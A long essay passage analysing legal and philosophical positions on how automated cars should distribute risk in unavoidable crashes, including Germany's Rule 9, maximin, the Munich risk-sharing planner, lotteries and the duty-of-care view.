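The ban on personal characteristics has wide support among lawyers. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, bases it on the equal value of every life and argues that states have a duty to outlaw software that selects victims by race, gender or age. The ban also rules out using age to predict who would survive a crash. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites crash research in which a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old driver in the other car. A planner that used such figures to minimise expected deaths would tend to steer towards the younger driver, even if nobody had programmed it to favour older people. Banning the use of age therefore makes the estimates less accurate and may lead to more deaths.

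### Vaccination and the refusal to offset

The next two parts of Rule 9 are hard to reconcile, because reducing the number of injuries can mean hitting one person instead of three. The Commission tried to explain its position in section 1.6 of its report. It began with the airliner judgment, which it advised lawmakers to follow while admitting that constitutional lawyers and moral philosophers dispute it.

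The Commission then conditionally accepted the ex ante argument. It said that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be compatible with dignity if it reduced the risk "to every single road user in equal measure". It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is still in everyone's interest.

In the next paragraph, however, the Ethics Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It called every killing by an automated vehicle wrong "without exception" and denied that anyone has a duty to die for others, even if there is no other way to save them. As a possible exception, it suggested that if several lives are already in imminent danger and all that matters is saving as many innocent people as possible, it may be reasonable to demand the action in which the fewest people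 die. The members could not fully agree on this and recommended further study.

Kirchmair thinks these paragraphs confuse matters completely, and von Ungern-Sternberg calls the findings "rather cryptic". They may make sense if we separate the general program from the individual death. A manufacturer might be allowed to reduce the number of victims overall, even though the lives saved would not make the bystander's death right. The Commission's comparison with airbags fits this reading, since fitting airbags is lawful even though they occasionally kill people.

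The vaccination comparison is open to the same objection as the ex ante argument. People who are only ever on the pavement gain nothing from option B, so it fails the Commission's own condition that risk be reduced equally for everyone. At most, the comparison justifies the rule among people who face roughly the same dangers.

### People who are already in danger

Hilgendorf gives a fuller account of the possible exception, asking readers to imagine a misanthropic programmer whose cars always kill as many people as they can in a dilemma. Anyone who finds this worse than killing as few as possible must accept that numbers matter in some way. Under the "degrees of wrong" that Hilgendorf proposes, killing an innocent person is always unlawful, but killing more innocent people is a greater wrong, so the law should require the lesser wrong.

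In Hilgendorf's example, three children run in front of a car. Driving straight on would hit all three, swerving right would hit two and swerving left would hit one. All three are in the same danger, so here he does see a hazard community. If the likely injuries are equally serious, the car should hit the one child. He considers it absurd to hit two or three on the ground that nobody may count lives.

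He reaches the opposite conclusion when the risk is unequal. Three badly injured people are lying in the road, and a fourth has managed to reach the roadside and is holding on to a signpost. A car approaching too fast to stop threatens only the three. Swerving would give them a chance of survival by taking one from the fourth, so the software should keep the car in its lane, even though more people will die.

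This account has the strange consequence that, in the case of the children, the law would require the car to do something the law also classes as wrong. Hilgendorf accepts this and gives the example of a pilot who must steer a crashing plane towards a thinly populated area. The few people living there would still be entitled to shoot the plane down in self-defence, because nothing justifies killing them.

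The exception also fits badly with the airliner judgment. The passengers and the people on the ground are all in imminent danger, and shooting down the plane kills only people who would probably die anyway. That looks like a case for minimising deaths, yet the Constitutional Court forbade shooting it down. Von Ungern-Sternberg finds the ban on minimising deaths "less convincing" where one of the groups cannot be saved. A defender of the court can answer that nobody knows at the time whether the passengers can be saved, and that the Frankfurt hijacker landed safely.

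### Whether the airliner ruling applies to cars

The car seems to differ from the airliner in two ways. Nobody knows who the victims will be, and the victims may well survive. Böning and Canny (2021), in *Easing the Brakes on Autonomous Driving*, reject the first distinction because the Constitutional Court struck down a statute, not an order to fire at a particular plane, and parliament could not have known the passengers' names when it passed the statute. They also warn that software always makes decisions about people nobody has yet identified, so this excuse would be available for every new system and would gradually weaken the protection of life.

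They do not think it matters much that a private company programs the car, because the state has to protect people from private conduct that would be unconstitutional if the state engaged in it. They still think software could be permissible if it reduces the risk for everybody immediately threatened, because such a program, unlike the Aviation Security Act, doesn't sacrifice one predetermined group. This would cover Hilgendorf's three children but not obviously option B, since the bystander is not under threat until the car swerves.

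The second distinction, which Kirchmair also draws, is better, and the court assumed that firing would in all likelihood kill everyone on board. A right not to be killed need not include a right never to be put at any risk for other people's safety. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room comes slightly closer to the oncoming traffic, and hardly anyone would call this a violation of dignity. So the rights-based position needs a threshold between this everyday risk and near-certain death, and none of these lawyers gives a figure. Hilgendorf agrees that the likelihood of injury should count, but doubts that cars will soon estimate it more precisely than "very likely" or "very unlikely".

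Uncertainty can also count against swerving. The pilots' association told the court that the hijackers' intentions would remain speculative until the end, and the judges treated this as a further reason against the power to shoot. A car's sensors can similarly be mistaken. If the three figures on the road are only shadows, swerving may kill the bystander without saving anyone, whereas staying in the lane would harm nobody.

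### Whether staying in the lane is a choice

Böning and Canny describe a proposal that a car should always keep to its initial path. If a car heading for one person swerves into another, it actively sacrifices the second person, whereas if it holds its course, it lets the first person die but sacrifices nobody. This is the familiar moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

The distinction is harder to draw for a car because, like Foot's tram, it runs people over itself even if it stays in its lane. The car must also have some program. Hilgendorf argues that deciding not to decide is still a decision for which somebody is responsible, and so is leaving the choice to a random number generator. This shows that the manufacturer must answer for option A, but not that A is as bad as B, because a person can be responsible both for harm they do and for harm they allow while having a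 stronger duty not to do harm than to prevent it.

A more serious difficulty is that the car may have no initial path. In the three-option case, the car is rounding a bend, so it must steer to stay in its lane and would leave the road if it did nothing. A planner also does not classify any of its candidate paths as inaction. Staying in the lane is the default only because traffic rules require it.

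Hilgendorf's argument also depends on when the situation is judged. He suggests in a footnote that if a crashing plane is still far from every possible crash site, everyone below could count as facing the same risk. When engineers write a car's software, the car is not yet heading for anybody. If the situation is judged at that point, all road users might form a hazard community, as Kirchmair suggests, and Hilgendorf loses his reason for protecting the person at the signpost. To keep it, he has to judge the situation when the car reaches the scene.

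Von Ungern-Sternberg therefore thinks the legislature should decide who counts as being in danger. The law could place the risk of being hit by an unstoppable car on anybody within reach, on all road users including people on pavements, on everyone on the roadway, or only on people in the car's own lane. The bystander in option B could be a victim under the first two definitions but not the last two. Von Ungern-Sternberg sees a practical advantage in narrow limits, because people can then predict where a car might go and act accordingly. This reasoning justifies protecting people on the pavement without relying on a distinction between doing and allowing harm, but it also makes their right something parliament could change.

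### Dissent in Germany and Austria

Von Ungern-Sternberg also rejects the ban on offsetting more directly, arguing that a state may, but need not, require cars to minimise deaths. Such a rule protects potential victims and, unlike an order to shoot, does not actively interfere with anyone's life. It also does not rank people by worth, because they fall into the larger or smaller group by chance. Societies already distribute risks of death in advance, for example through compulsory vaccination or the US draft lottery during the Vietnam War.

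Which group a person falls into may not be a coincidence. Most cyclists ride alone, while buses carry dozens of people, so cyclists would be in the smaller group far more often than bus passengers. A rule that counts lives would therefore not give everyone the equal chance that the lottery was meant to provide.

Austrian lawyers also disagree with one another. According to Kirchmair, Iris Eisenberger was the first in Austria to take a position on programming cars for such dilemmas. She considers it inadmissible to write an algorithm that selects the option with the fewest deaths, and thinks this would violate human dignity in Austria too. As a contrasting view, Kirchmair cites Christoph Bezemek and Harald Eberhard, who were willing to apply a proportionality test to shooting down a hijacked plane, though their view on cars can only be inferred from this. Austria's constitution has no explicit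 guarantee of dignity comparable to Germany's, which makes the strict German position harder to derive there.

### The three-option case

Rule 9 and Hilgendorf's account exclude option B, because the bystander is uninvolved and was safe. The choice between A and C is less clear. The Ethics Commission held that a car's user has no duty to die for others and that protecting oneself does not automatically come second to protecting innocent people, which favours A. But it repeated that those who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard has published the objection that passengers always take part in creating such risks. If the people crossing count as uninvolved, the passenger must bear the danger and the car should choose C.

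Hilgendorf's reasoning leads to A, since the car is already heading for the three and threatens nobody else. Jutta Stender-Vorwachs and Hans Steege, whom Kirchmair quotes, would also oppose a law requiring C, because they think putting pedestrians' lives before the occupant's violates dignity.

A is also the maximin choice, but only because each person crossing faces a low risk. If that risk were 0.60 instead of 0.20, the maximin choice would be B, where the highest risk is 0.40. Under the rights-based position, the car would still stay in its lane, although the expected number of deaths would be 1.80, compared with 0.40 under B. Hilgendorf says the principle stays the same however many lives are at stake. He also expects that people facing such a decision would grow more uneasy as the numbers rose and would eventually choose to kill the smaller group. He adds that the criminal law can excuse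 them without justifying what they did.

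## The case for sharing risk fairly

When a car overtakes a cyclist, leaving a wide gap brings its passenger closer to oncoming traffic, while leaving a narrow one puts the cyclist in more danger. The car's planner therefore divides risk between them, even if nobody ever gets hurt. Some philosophers and engineers think the moral question is how cars should spread risk across all their driving. They treat a crash like the three-option case as an extreme example of dividing risk.

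A car must accept some risk in order to drive, so it cannot avoid dividing risk among people. Geisslinger and colleagues point to the "freezing robot problem", in which a machine that accepts no chance of a collision never moves. Governments already decide how much danger to accept in exchange for mobility when they set speed limits and minimum distances between vehicles, though they rarely express that amount as a number.

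In *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, Santoni de Sio (2021) traces the academic debate to 2014, when Patrick Lin, Jason Millar and others began publishing thought experiments about cars that must hit somebody. Later papers turned to safety, inequality and distributive justice, the fair division of benefits and burdens.

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 researchers and industry specialists about an everyday case. In a video, an automated car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the overtaking ban. Their answers show that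 safety, law and punctuality can conflict even when no fatal crash is imminent, but a sample of 18 experts recruited through the researchers' contacts and further referrals can't establish what the public wants.

### The European expert report of 2020

In 2019 the European Commission set up a group of fourteen independent experts, including philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and transport engineers. Jean-François Bonnefon chaired it and Santoni de Sio was its rapporteur. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), made twenty recommendations, and the fifth and sixth deal with who bears risk.

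Recommendation 5 compares each group's share of the harm with its share of the time people spend on the road. If cyclists accounted for 4 per cent of that time and 12 per cent of deaths, for example, their ratio would be three. Regulators could then require manufacturers to show how their cars bring the ratio down, for instance by slowing near cyclists or giving them more space in ways that disadvantage other people. Bonnefon and colleagues see this as correcting an inequality that partly results from how people drive now, and deny that it values cyclists more highly.

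The proposal applies only if the car can recognise the group reliably, the group's ratio really is high, and the total harm to any other group does not rise above its current level. The last condition still allows a setting to give up some of the safety that automation would bring to other groups. Suppose 100 car occupants die each year today and automation alone would reduce that to 40. A setting that protected cyclists but left 45 occupants dead would comply, although five of them would have lived under a different setting.

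Recommendation 6 applies the same principles to dilemmas. Bonnefon and colleagues say it may be impermissible to let a car actively decide to hit a specific individual, and hard to pinpoint when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma. They therefore consider a car's behaviour "by default acceptable" if the car followed the report's principles throughout the events that led to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented it. They don't define the right outcome of each crash.

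This is a sensible way to judge how a car got into a dangerous situation, but it does not determine what the car should do next. Two cars could approach the three-option case equally carefully, and one could then brake while the other swerved onto the pavement. Both would pass the test unless the principles of risk distribution excluded one of the manoeuvres. But Recommendation 5 compares whole groups of road users over long periods, rather than five people on a bend.

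Refusing to separate ordinary driving from dilemmas causes another difficulty. The experts suggest that cars might be more cautious around young children, who are less predictable, and around wheelchair users. But Germany's Ethics Commission forbade software to distinguish between people by age or physical constitution when it cannot avoid harm. Slowing down for a child seems harmless, but if the same cost function also governs the car's choices in a crash, the extra weight that made the car slow down will also steer it towards an adult, unless an engineer decides at what point to switch that weight off.

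### Leben's maximin rule

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed an exact rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). It comes from John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. Harsanyi thought that people in this position would choose the highest average. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, which is maximin. Leben applies maximin to each person's probability of survival:

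1. For every available action, the car estimates each person's probability of survival.
2. It finds the lowest of these probabilities under each action.
3. It takes the action whose lowest probability is the highest.
4. If several actions tie, it sets the tied values aside and compares the next lowest.
5. If nothing separates the actions, it picks one at random.

John Danaher, who later joined the European expert group, gives an example in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017). A car can brake and hit four pedestrians, each of whom would have a 0.05 chance of surviving, or swerve into a wall and leave its passenger a 0.01 chance. Anyone the car does not hit survives with probability 0.99. The algorithm compares the lowest survival chance under each option and chooses the option where it is higher, so the car brakes. Braking leads to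 3.81 expected deaths, compared with 1.03 for swerving.

People behind Rawls's veil might well object to maximin. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five would survive with probability 0.24 if the car braked and 0.79 if it swerved. This difference doesn't count under maximin, because the choice depends only on the worst position, however unlikely a person is to occupy it. With 999 pedestrians instead of four, the chance of being the passenger would be one in a thousand, and the car would still brake.

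Maximin conflicts with continuity, a standard condition on rational preferences. Suppose a person prefers a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a terrible one. Continuity requires that they find some gamble between the good and terrible outcomes exactly as attractive as the middling one. Under maximin there is no such gamble, because even the smallest chance of the terrible outcome makes a gamble worse than the middling outcome.

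Another objection is that Leben's rule distributes probabilities of survival. Survival is a good, but a probability of survival may not be one in Rawls's sense, since the passenger will end up either alive or dead. The rule is also only partly cautious, because it assumes the worst about which position a person will occupy but not about what happens to them there. A person who assumed the worst about both would expect to die in any position that carried a risk of death, and so could not rank the three options.

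Leben replies, in Danaher's summary, that the result will seem less strange to anyone who takes the veil seriously, and that every rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben also gives a deeper reason not to rely on intuition, arguing that human moral psychology evolved to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, so engineers should work on that problem directly instead of imitating our psychology. This may explain why intuitions are unreliable, but it does not explain why self-interested people would agree to a rule that gives them a 0.24 chance of survival when another would give them 0.79.

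Maximin also creates the wrong incentive in the case of the two cyclists, because it directs the car at the rider with the helmet. As with harm minimisation, the practical effect would be small as long as such choices are rare. The tie-break also needs clarifying. If all five people in Danaher's example had a 0.05 chance of survival when hit, the lowest values for braking and swerving would tie. If the car then removed one 0.05 from each list, the lowest remaining value would be 0.05 for braking and 0.99 for swerving, so it would swerve and save the four. If it removed every 0.05 at once, only values of 0.99 would remain in both lists, and it would choose at random.

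### The formula of the Munich planner

Geisslinger and colleagues, who work at the Technical University of Munich, combine several principles because they think no single one is enough. TUM (2023) announced the result, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making an either/or choice. When no valid path remains, the planner ranks the paths by this formula alone:

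risk cost = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × inequality + *w*₃ × worst harm − *w*₁ × responsibility discount

In the definitions below, *n* is the number of road users the car has detected and *H*ᵢ is the estimated harm to road user *i* in a collision. *R*ᵢ is that person's risk, meaning the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, taken at the most dangerous moment along the path.

| Term | How the planner calculates it | Principle behind it |
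|---|---|---|
| Average risk | sum of all *R*ᵢ, divided by *n* | minimise the total |
| Inequality | difference in risk between each pair of road users, averaged over all pairs | treat people equally |
| Worst harm | the highest *H*ᵢ, raised to a power γ of at least 1 | give priority to the worst-off |
| Responsibility discount | sum of *r*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is at least 0 and less than 1 | those who create a danger should bear more of it |

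The harm figure tracks the probability of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so if a lost leg on one path is as likely as a death on another, the planner can't rank the first path above the second.

The worst-harm term needs the exponent γ because it doesn't account for how likely a collision is. A path might carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5. Its risk is only 0.0005, but without a correction the 0.5 would far outweigh the other terms in the sum. Setting γ to 10, for example, reduces it to about 0.001.

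The responsibility discount gives less weight to the risk faced by people who caused the danger. If a pedestrian has *r* = 0.3, 70 per cent of their risk counts towards the average. Because *r* is always below 1 and the discount has the same weight as the average, increasing a responsible person's risk never improves a plan's score by itself. This holds only if the discount is also divided by *n*, but the published equation omits that division.

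Responsibility has three sources. The planner works out the area that each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule, and anyone who collides outside that area may be at fault. Motorists always receive a small value of *r* because heavy, fast vehicles cause most of the danger on the road. A driver who had room to avoid a collision, such as one who runs into the car in front, bears more responsibility than one who did not.

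The car applies the maximum acceptable risk before it scores the options, so this limit alone can determine its choice. If the limit were 0.30 for each person and option A met all the other requirements, the car would brake in its lane whatever the weights were.

### What the simulations tested

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from Europe, the United States and China, some recorded from real traffic and others constructed by researchers to represent critical situations. They gave all the principles equal weight and compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a "standard" one, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility discount because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

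Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the hundred highest values for each group. Other road users faced considerably lower risks under the ethical planner than under the selfish one. The reduction was largest for pedestrians and cyclists, though they still faced the most risk because collisions hurt them more. The ethical planner raised the car's own risk only slightly, by less than it reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists.

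The simulated collisions are less encouraging, with total harm to people outside the car about the same under the ethical and the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the risk model and partly to the small number of accidents. Either explanation may be right, but the collisions matter more than the risk scores, because the scores come from the same kind of model that produced the risk estimates the planner was minimising.

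The choice of baselines also limits what the experiment can show. A planner that accounts for other people's risk should do better for them than one that ignores it. To find out whether the equality and worst-harm terms add anything, the researchers would need to compare their planner with one that minimises total risk alone.

Geisslinger later wrote a dissertation on the framework, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), and Leben was one of the examiners. Tolksdorf and colleagues address a different weakness in their 2026 simulations. They say planners usually work with the car's own uncertainty about its surroundings, although a cyclist may know less about the car's intentions than the car knows about the cyclist. Their results with the collective setting support the idea that a car can take on some risk with little disadvantage, at least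 in simulation.

### The planner on the bend

In the three-option case, the worst-harm term is the same for A, B and C, so it cancels out. If nobody gets a responsibility discount, the result depends on the average and the inequality between the five people.

| Option | Average risk | Inequality | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| B: swerve onto the pavement | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
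| C: swerve into a barrier | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, A and B tie. The car brakes if inequality counts for slightly more than the average, and swerves at the bystander if it counts for slightly less. Whoever sets the weight has therefore made the moral decision, as with the simpler score based on total risk and highest individual risk.

The full formula can also change its choice because of a person who faces no risk, which a fair rule should not do and its designers presumably did not intend. Suppose the car detects a sixth person, who is standing well out of the way and is safe under either option. A now scores 0.22 and B scores 0.20, so the car swerves onto the pavement. The extra person lowers the average risk of both options, but lowers the inequality only of B, from 0.16 to about 0.13, while that of A stays at 0.12. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of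 road users so that this number won't distort the result. The division keeps the scores within the same range, but the ranking can still change.

### Two meanings of "uninvolved"

None of these formulas gives the bystander special protection. Hübner and White argue that a car should not draw uninvolved people into a crash, even to reduce the number of deaths. They would minimise harm only among those already involved. They offer two definitions of "uninvolved", one based on Foot and the other on Thomson, and do not choose between them.

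Under the definition inspired by Foot, people are uninvolved if they would be unharmed if the car took no action. They have a negative right not to be hit, whereas people already in the car's path have only a positive right to be saved. The definition based on Thomson depends on people's circumstances. A person in a café can reasonably expect to be safe, has not chosen to enter traffic, and may gain nothing from automated cars. They therefore have a stronger claim to be spared than someone who knowingly entered the road.

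Both definitions protect the bystander, but they give different answers in the three-option case. Under the first definition, the passenger is also uninvolved, because braking would leave the passenger unharmed, so only option A remains. Under the second, the passenger counts as involved for having chosen to travel by car, as do the people crossing. The car then minimises harm among those four people and selects C, because 0.50 is less than 0.60. The first definition also fully protects a motorist in the next lane, while the second gives that motorist little protection.

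Hübner and White think fixed limits of this kind have practical advantages. Other drivers can more easily predict a car that never swerves into an occupied lane than one that recalculates the expected harm of every option, and errors in the estimates affect a fixed limit less. Hübner and White also criticise surveys on crash dilemmas for showing only people who are on the road or stepping onto it, where there is little reason to consider anything but the number of people harmed.

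Risk sharing cannot give people on the pavement absolute protection, because every car that drives past them imposes some tiny risk. The protection must therefore be a threshold or an extra weight, and somebody has to choose its size. The second definition also fits pedestrian crossings poorly, because a person using one has entered the road but can expect to be safe there almost as reasonably as someone in a café.

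### Judging fault in milliseconds

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen gives responsibility more weight than Hübner and White do. In one example, three students race each other home from a party and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering at Sven, who is walking along the footpath. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to hit Sven, because the students created the danger and should bear the risk. They don't deserve to die, but they have lost their right not to bear it.

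In a companion example, the three runners are in a marathon, and a misleading sign has sent them onto an open road. They jump into traffic just as suddenly, but could not have known they were creating a danger. Their rights are intact, and Kauppinen would steer towards the one man on the footpath to save them. In this account, a person is responsible only if they could have known of the risk, acted voluntarily, and had a reasonable alternative.

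A camera would record almost the same scene in both examples. Human drivers might recognise a marathon from the runners' clothes. Kauppinen thinks people make such judgments fairly well, though not infallibly, but that present and near-future cars cannot make them. Geisslinger and colleagues' method only checks whether a road user has left the area the rules allow, so it would probably treat the students and the lost runners alike. They acknowledge the problem, contrasting a careless pedestrian with one running for their life.

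Better software might recognise a marathon, but it would still have only a fraction of a second to infer what each person knew, when a court with witnesses may take months. Wrongly finding fault is also worse than missing it, because the car then steers danger towards an innocent person for something they did not do. A car that misses fault just minimises harm as it would have done anyway. That is a reason to keep the discount small and restrict it to plain violations such as driving through a red light.

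Kauppinen concludes more broadly that automated cars may save lives overall but fail to save "the right lives", so people might have to take over the driving wherever cars mix closely with pedestrians. He accepts that this would probably mean more accidents in total. The proposal assumes that a passenger can take control in time to judge who is at fault. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a simulator study in which the system failed just before a curve, participants had two seconds to react, and none kept the car on the road.

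One of Kauppinen's conclusions doesn't depend on knowing what anyone was thinking. Suppose a well-maintained automated car goes out of control and can either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or go into a ravine, endangering its user, Jerry. Jerry has done nothing wrong, but unlike Janey, he chose to travel in a way that he knew could endanger others. A driver in his position might be entitled to save their own life. A programmer is a stranger to both people, so doesn't have that justification and should by default direct more of the risk to Jerry.

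Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin disagree, arguing that Jerry did only what other users of such cars do and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck may free Jerry from blame, but that Janey is even less responsible for the situation. This answer is persuasive if Jerry had a reasonable alternative, but weaker for somebody who cannot drive or walk far and has no bus service.

On Kauppinen's view, the right choice in the three-option case is A if the people crossing ran out recklessly, C if they had no way of knowing about the danger, and never B.

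### Drawing lots

Since Jerry is only slightly responsible, Kauppinen suggests that the car should choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering him and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. Unlike a human driver, software can easily randomise like this in an emergency.

Long before the debate about cars, John Taurek denied that numbers matter when we can rescue only one of two groups of strangers. He proposed giving everyone the same chance, for instance by tossing a coin. Bradley's *Saving People and Flipping Coins* points out that this is partly a principle about how to decide, whereas "save the greater number" is about what to do in the end. A lottery can therefore be a fair procedure and still produce the same result as a rule we would reject.

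A lottery can share the risk in the three-option case exactly. If the car chooses A ten times in nineteen, B five times and C four times, each of the five people has the same risk:

(10/19) × 0.20 = (5/19) × 0.40 = (4/19) × 0.50 ≈ 0.105

This improves on maximin by its own standard, because the highest individual risk falls from 0.20 under A to 0.105. Leben uses chance only to break ties, but anyone who wants the worst-off person to fare as well as possible before the event has a reason to use it throughout. In a hundred repetitions, about 53 people would die, compared with 60 under A and 40 under B. About 32 of them would be people crossing the road, and the rest would be split equally between people on the pavement and passengers.

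The lottery achieves this by endangering the bystander and the passenger, who face no risk under A. Equal shares seem fair if everyone has the same claim to safety, but equality is the wrong aim if the people crossing ran out recklessly or the bystander is uninvolved. Lotteries also make a car less predictable, which loses one of the advantages that Hübner and White claim for fixed limits. The family of a bystander killed on an unlucky draw may find little comfort in the procedure.

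### Setting the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum risk open. They want all road users to reach a consensus on them, and they plan to study what users prefer. They also suggest that different countries, or even individuals, might want different settings. Individual settings are hard to reconcile with a consensus among all road users, because one passenger's preferred setting changes the risk to everybody outside the car. Kauppinen would let users choose to sacrifice themselves, but not to protect themselves at an innocent person's expense.

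Public opinion is unlikely to supply the numbers. A British project supported by the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund held workshops and a survey on the ethics of self-driving vehicles. It concluded, among other things, that these vehicles should protect all road users equally. That could mean giving each person's risk the same weight, which favours B, or leaving everybody with the same risk, which favours the lottery. It could also mean making cycling as safe as driving, the aim of Recommendation 5. Workshop participants wanted vehicles always to obey the rules of the road, while survey respondents preferred breaking a rule to causing an injury.

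### Offsetting lives under another name

Supporters of risk sharing often say that it replaces life-and-death decisions with the question of who bears what risk. This is true of most driving. A car that leaves a cyclist more room sacrifices nobody and changes everyone's chances only slightly. But the average-risk term is the total risk divided by the number of people. If that term has most of the weight, the planner chooses B for the same reason a harm-minimising rule does, and exposes the bystander to the same 0.40 risk of death. People who think this treats the bystander's life as exchangeable will still think so even though the formula also contains an inequality term.

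Defenders of this position can give a better reply by looking beyond the single crash. Someone who is always on the pavement loses from option B, but might bear no more risk than others over a lifetime if cars also slowed down near pavements every day. Fairness would then concern each person's total burden, so a bad share in one rare situation could be acceptable. Harm minimisation cannot take this into account, because it depends only on total harm, regardless of how much each person has already borne.

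A planner that scores one scene at a time has no record of those burdens. The comparison in Recommendation 5 measures them, at least for groups. If pedestrians already suffer more than their share of harm, as Recommendation 5 suggests vulnerable road users in general may, then A and B both add to an existing inequality, since the people crossing are pedestrians too. Sharing risk fairly across all driving would then favour C, which the planner's formula ranks last.

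## The case for having no rule about victims

Harm minimisation, the rights-based position and risk sharing all give a car some principle for deciding whom to endanger when it cannot avoid harm, but some engineers and philosophers think it needs none. They want a car that drives carefully, obeys the law and brakes hard in an emergency, without software that compares possible victims. In the three-option case, such a car would take option A and brake in its lane because it brakes in every emergency, without anyone having weighed the people crossing against the bystander.

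Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who studies automated driving, says manufacturers generally describe their work as programming cars to be safe, and say they are not really programming trolley problems (interview in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, 2023).

### How planning for crashes differs from the trolley problem

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) describe a truck that leaves its lane and heads for an automated car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would probably kill an elderly pedestrian. They think the scenario's resemblance to Thomson's switch case is misleading.

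Thomson's passer-by decides alone and on the spot, and may consider only a few facts, whereas engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and citizens can negotiate a car's plan beforehand, using any consideration they find relevant. Trolley cases also leave out moral and legal responsibility, but a real crash leads to lawsuits and blame. Finally, the outcomes in trolley cases are known, while a car can only estimate how heavy the truck is, how slippery the road is, and whether the truck driver will steer back or the pedestrian will jump clear. Nyholm and Smids point out that people who would refuse to do something certain to kill the pedestrian might accept a 1 per cent risk of killing him to save five passengers. Trolley cases don't show where the limit lies between those two levels of risk.

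These are good reasons not to copy verdicts on trolley cases into software, but they don't support having no rule. Nyholm and Smids don't think so either. They call it an "unacceptable omission" to leave a car unprepared for such a crash. In a footnote, they add that minimising expected deaths may be easier to justify when planning ahead than when judging how a driver reacted.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, is more dismissive. Himmelreich objects that trolley cases make assumptions that fit badly together, given the limits of the technology. For example, the car must have too little control to avoid a collision but enough to select the person it hits. The cases also seem to call for a moral answer when society needs a political one. Himmelreich would rather discuss ordinary situations, such as a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view of the pavement. Slowing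 down protects pedestrians but delays traffic, and software makes the same trade-off at every crossing. In *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, Himmelreich calls extreme situations "a distraction" from these harder questions.

Heather Roff, who wrote the Brookings paper on the folly of trolleys, likewise thinks many other design choices matter far more morally. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Commonsense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), want developers and regulators to test whether cars show the common sense people expect of a human driver.

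This is sound advice about where regulators should spend their time, since speed at crossings affects far more people than the three-option case will. It is less useful to an engineer whose car will sometimes encounter that rare case. The everyday questions also raise the question of how to share risk.

### Why engineers would simply brake

Engineers often reply that a good car would never get into such a situation. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* (2016) reports the view that a car facing the dilemma has already made a mistake. David Twohig, who used to work for the robotaxi company Waymo, went further in August 2026. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, in the French magazine Caradisiac, questions his claim that the dilemma is a myth because, in theory, an automated car would always be able to prevent the accident.

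The reply works for the three-option case as described. A cautious car takes a bend slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, so it would have stopped before reaching the three people. But however carefully a car drives, a truck may cross into its lane or a child may run out from behind a parked van. To rule out every such collision, the car would have to crawl past every parked van, which is close to the freezing robot problem.

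*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* makes a better argument, based on how cars move. It concludes that a car facing a supposed dilemma always does best to perform its best emergency stop. Tyres have a limited amount of grip, which braking and steering share. If *a* is the greatest deceleration that the road allows, braking and sideways acceleration must satisfy

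braking² + sideways² ≤ *a*²

A car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, braking at about 7.8 m/s², stops in roughly 12 metres. If it uses 60 per cent of its grip to swerve, only 80 per cent remains for braking, and it needs about 15 metres. A car that only brakes would hit someone 10 metres ahead at 22 km/h, while a car that also swerves would still be travelling at 30 km/h after the same distance. Swerving therefore means hitting somebody harder, unless the new path is clear.

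The figures in the three-option case fit this pattern, since the bystander's risk under B is twice that of each person crossing under A. The total risk is still lower under B because only one person is at risk. Braking makes each impact gentler, but a gentler impact with three people doesn't necessarily do less harm than a harder one with one person.

### The duty of care

Gerdes and engineers at Ford developed the most detailed version of this position in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022). They start from the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure other road users. They treat traffic law and related court decisions as a social contract that already settles what drivers owe each other. In their view, developers only have to translate this contract into engineering requirements, with "no need for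 new laws or endless philosophical debate".

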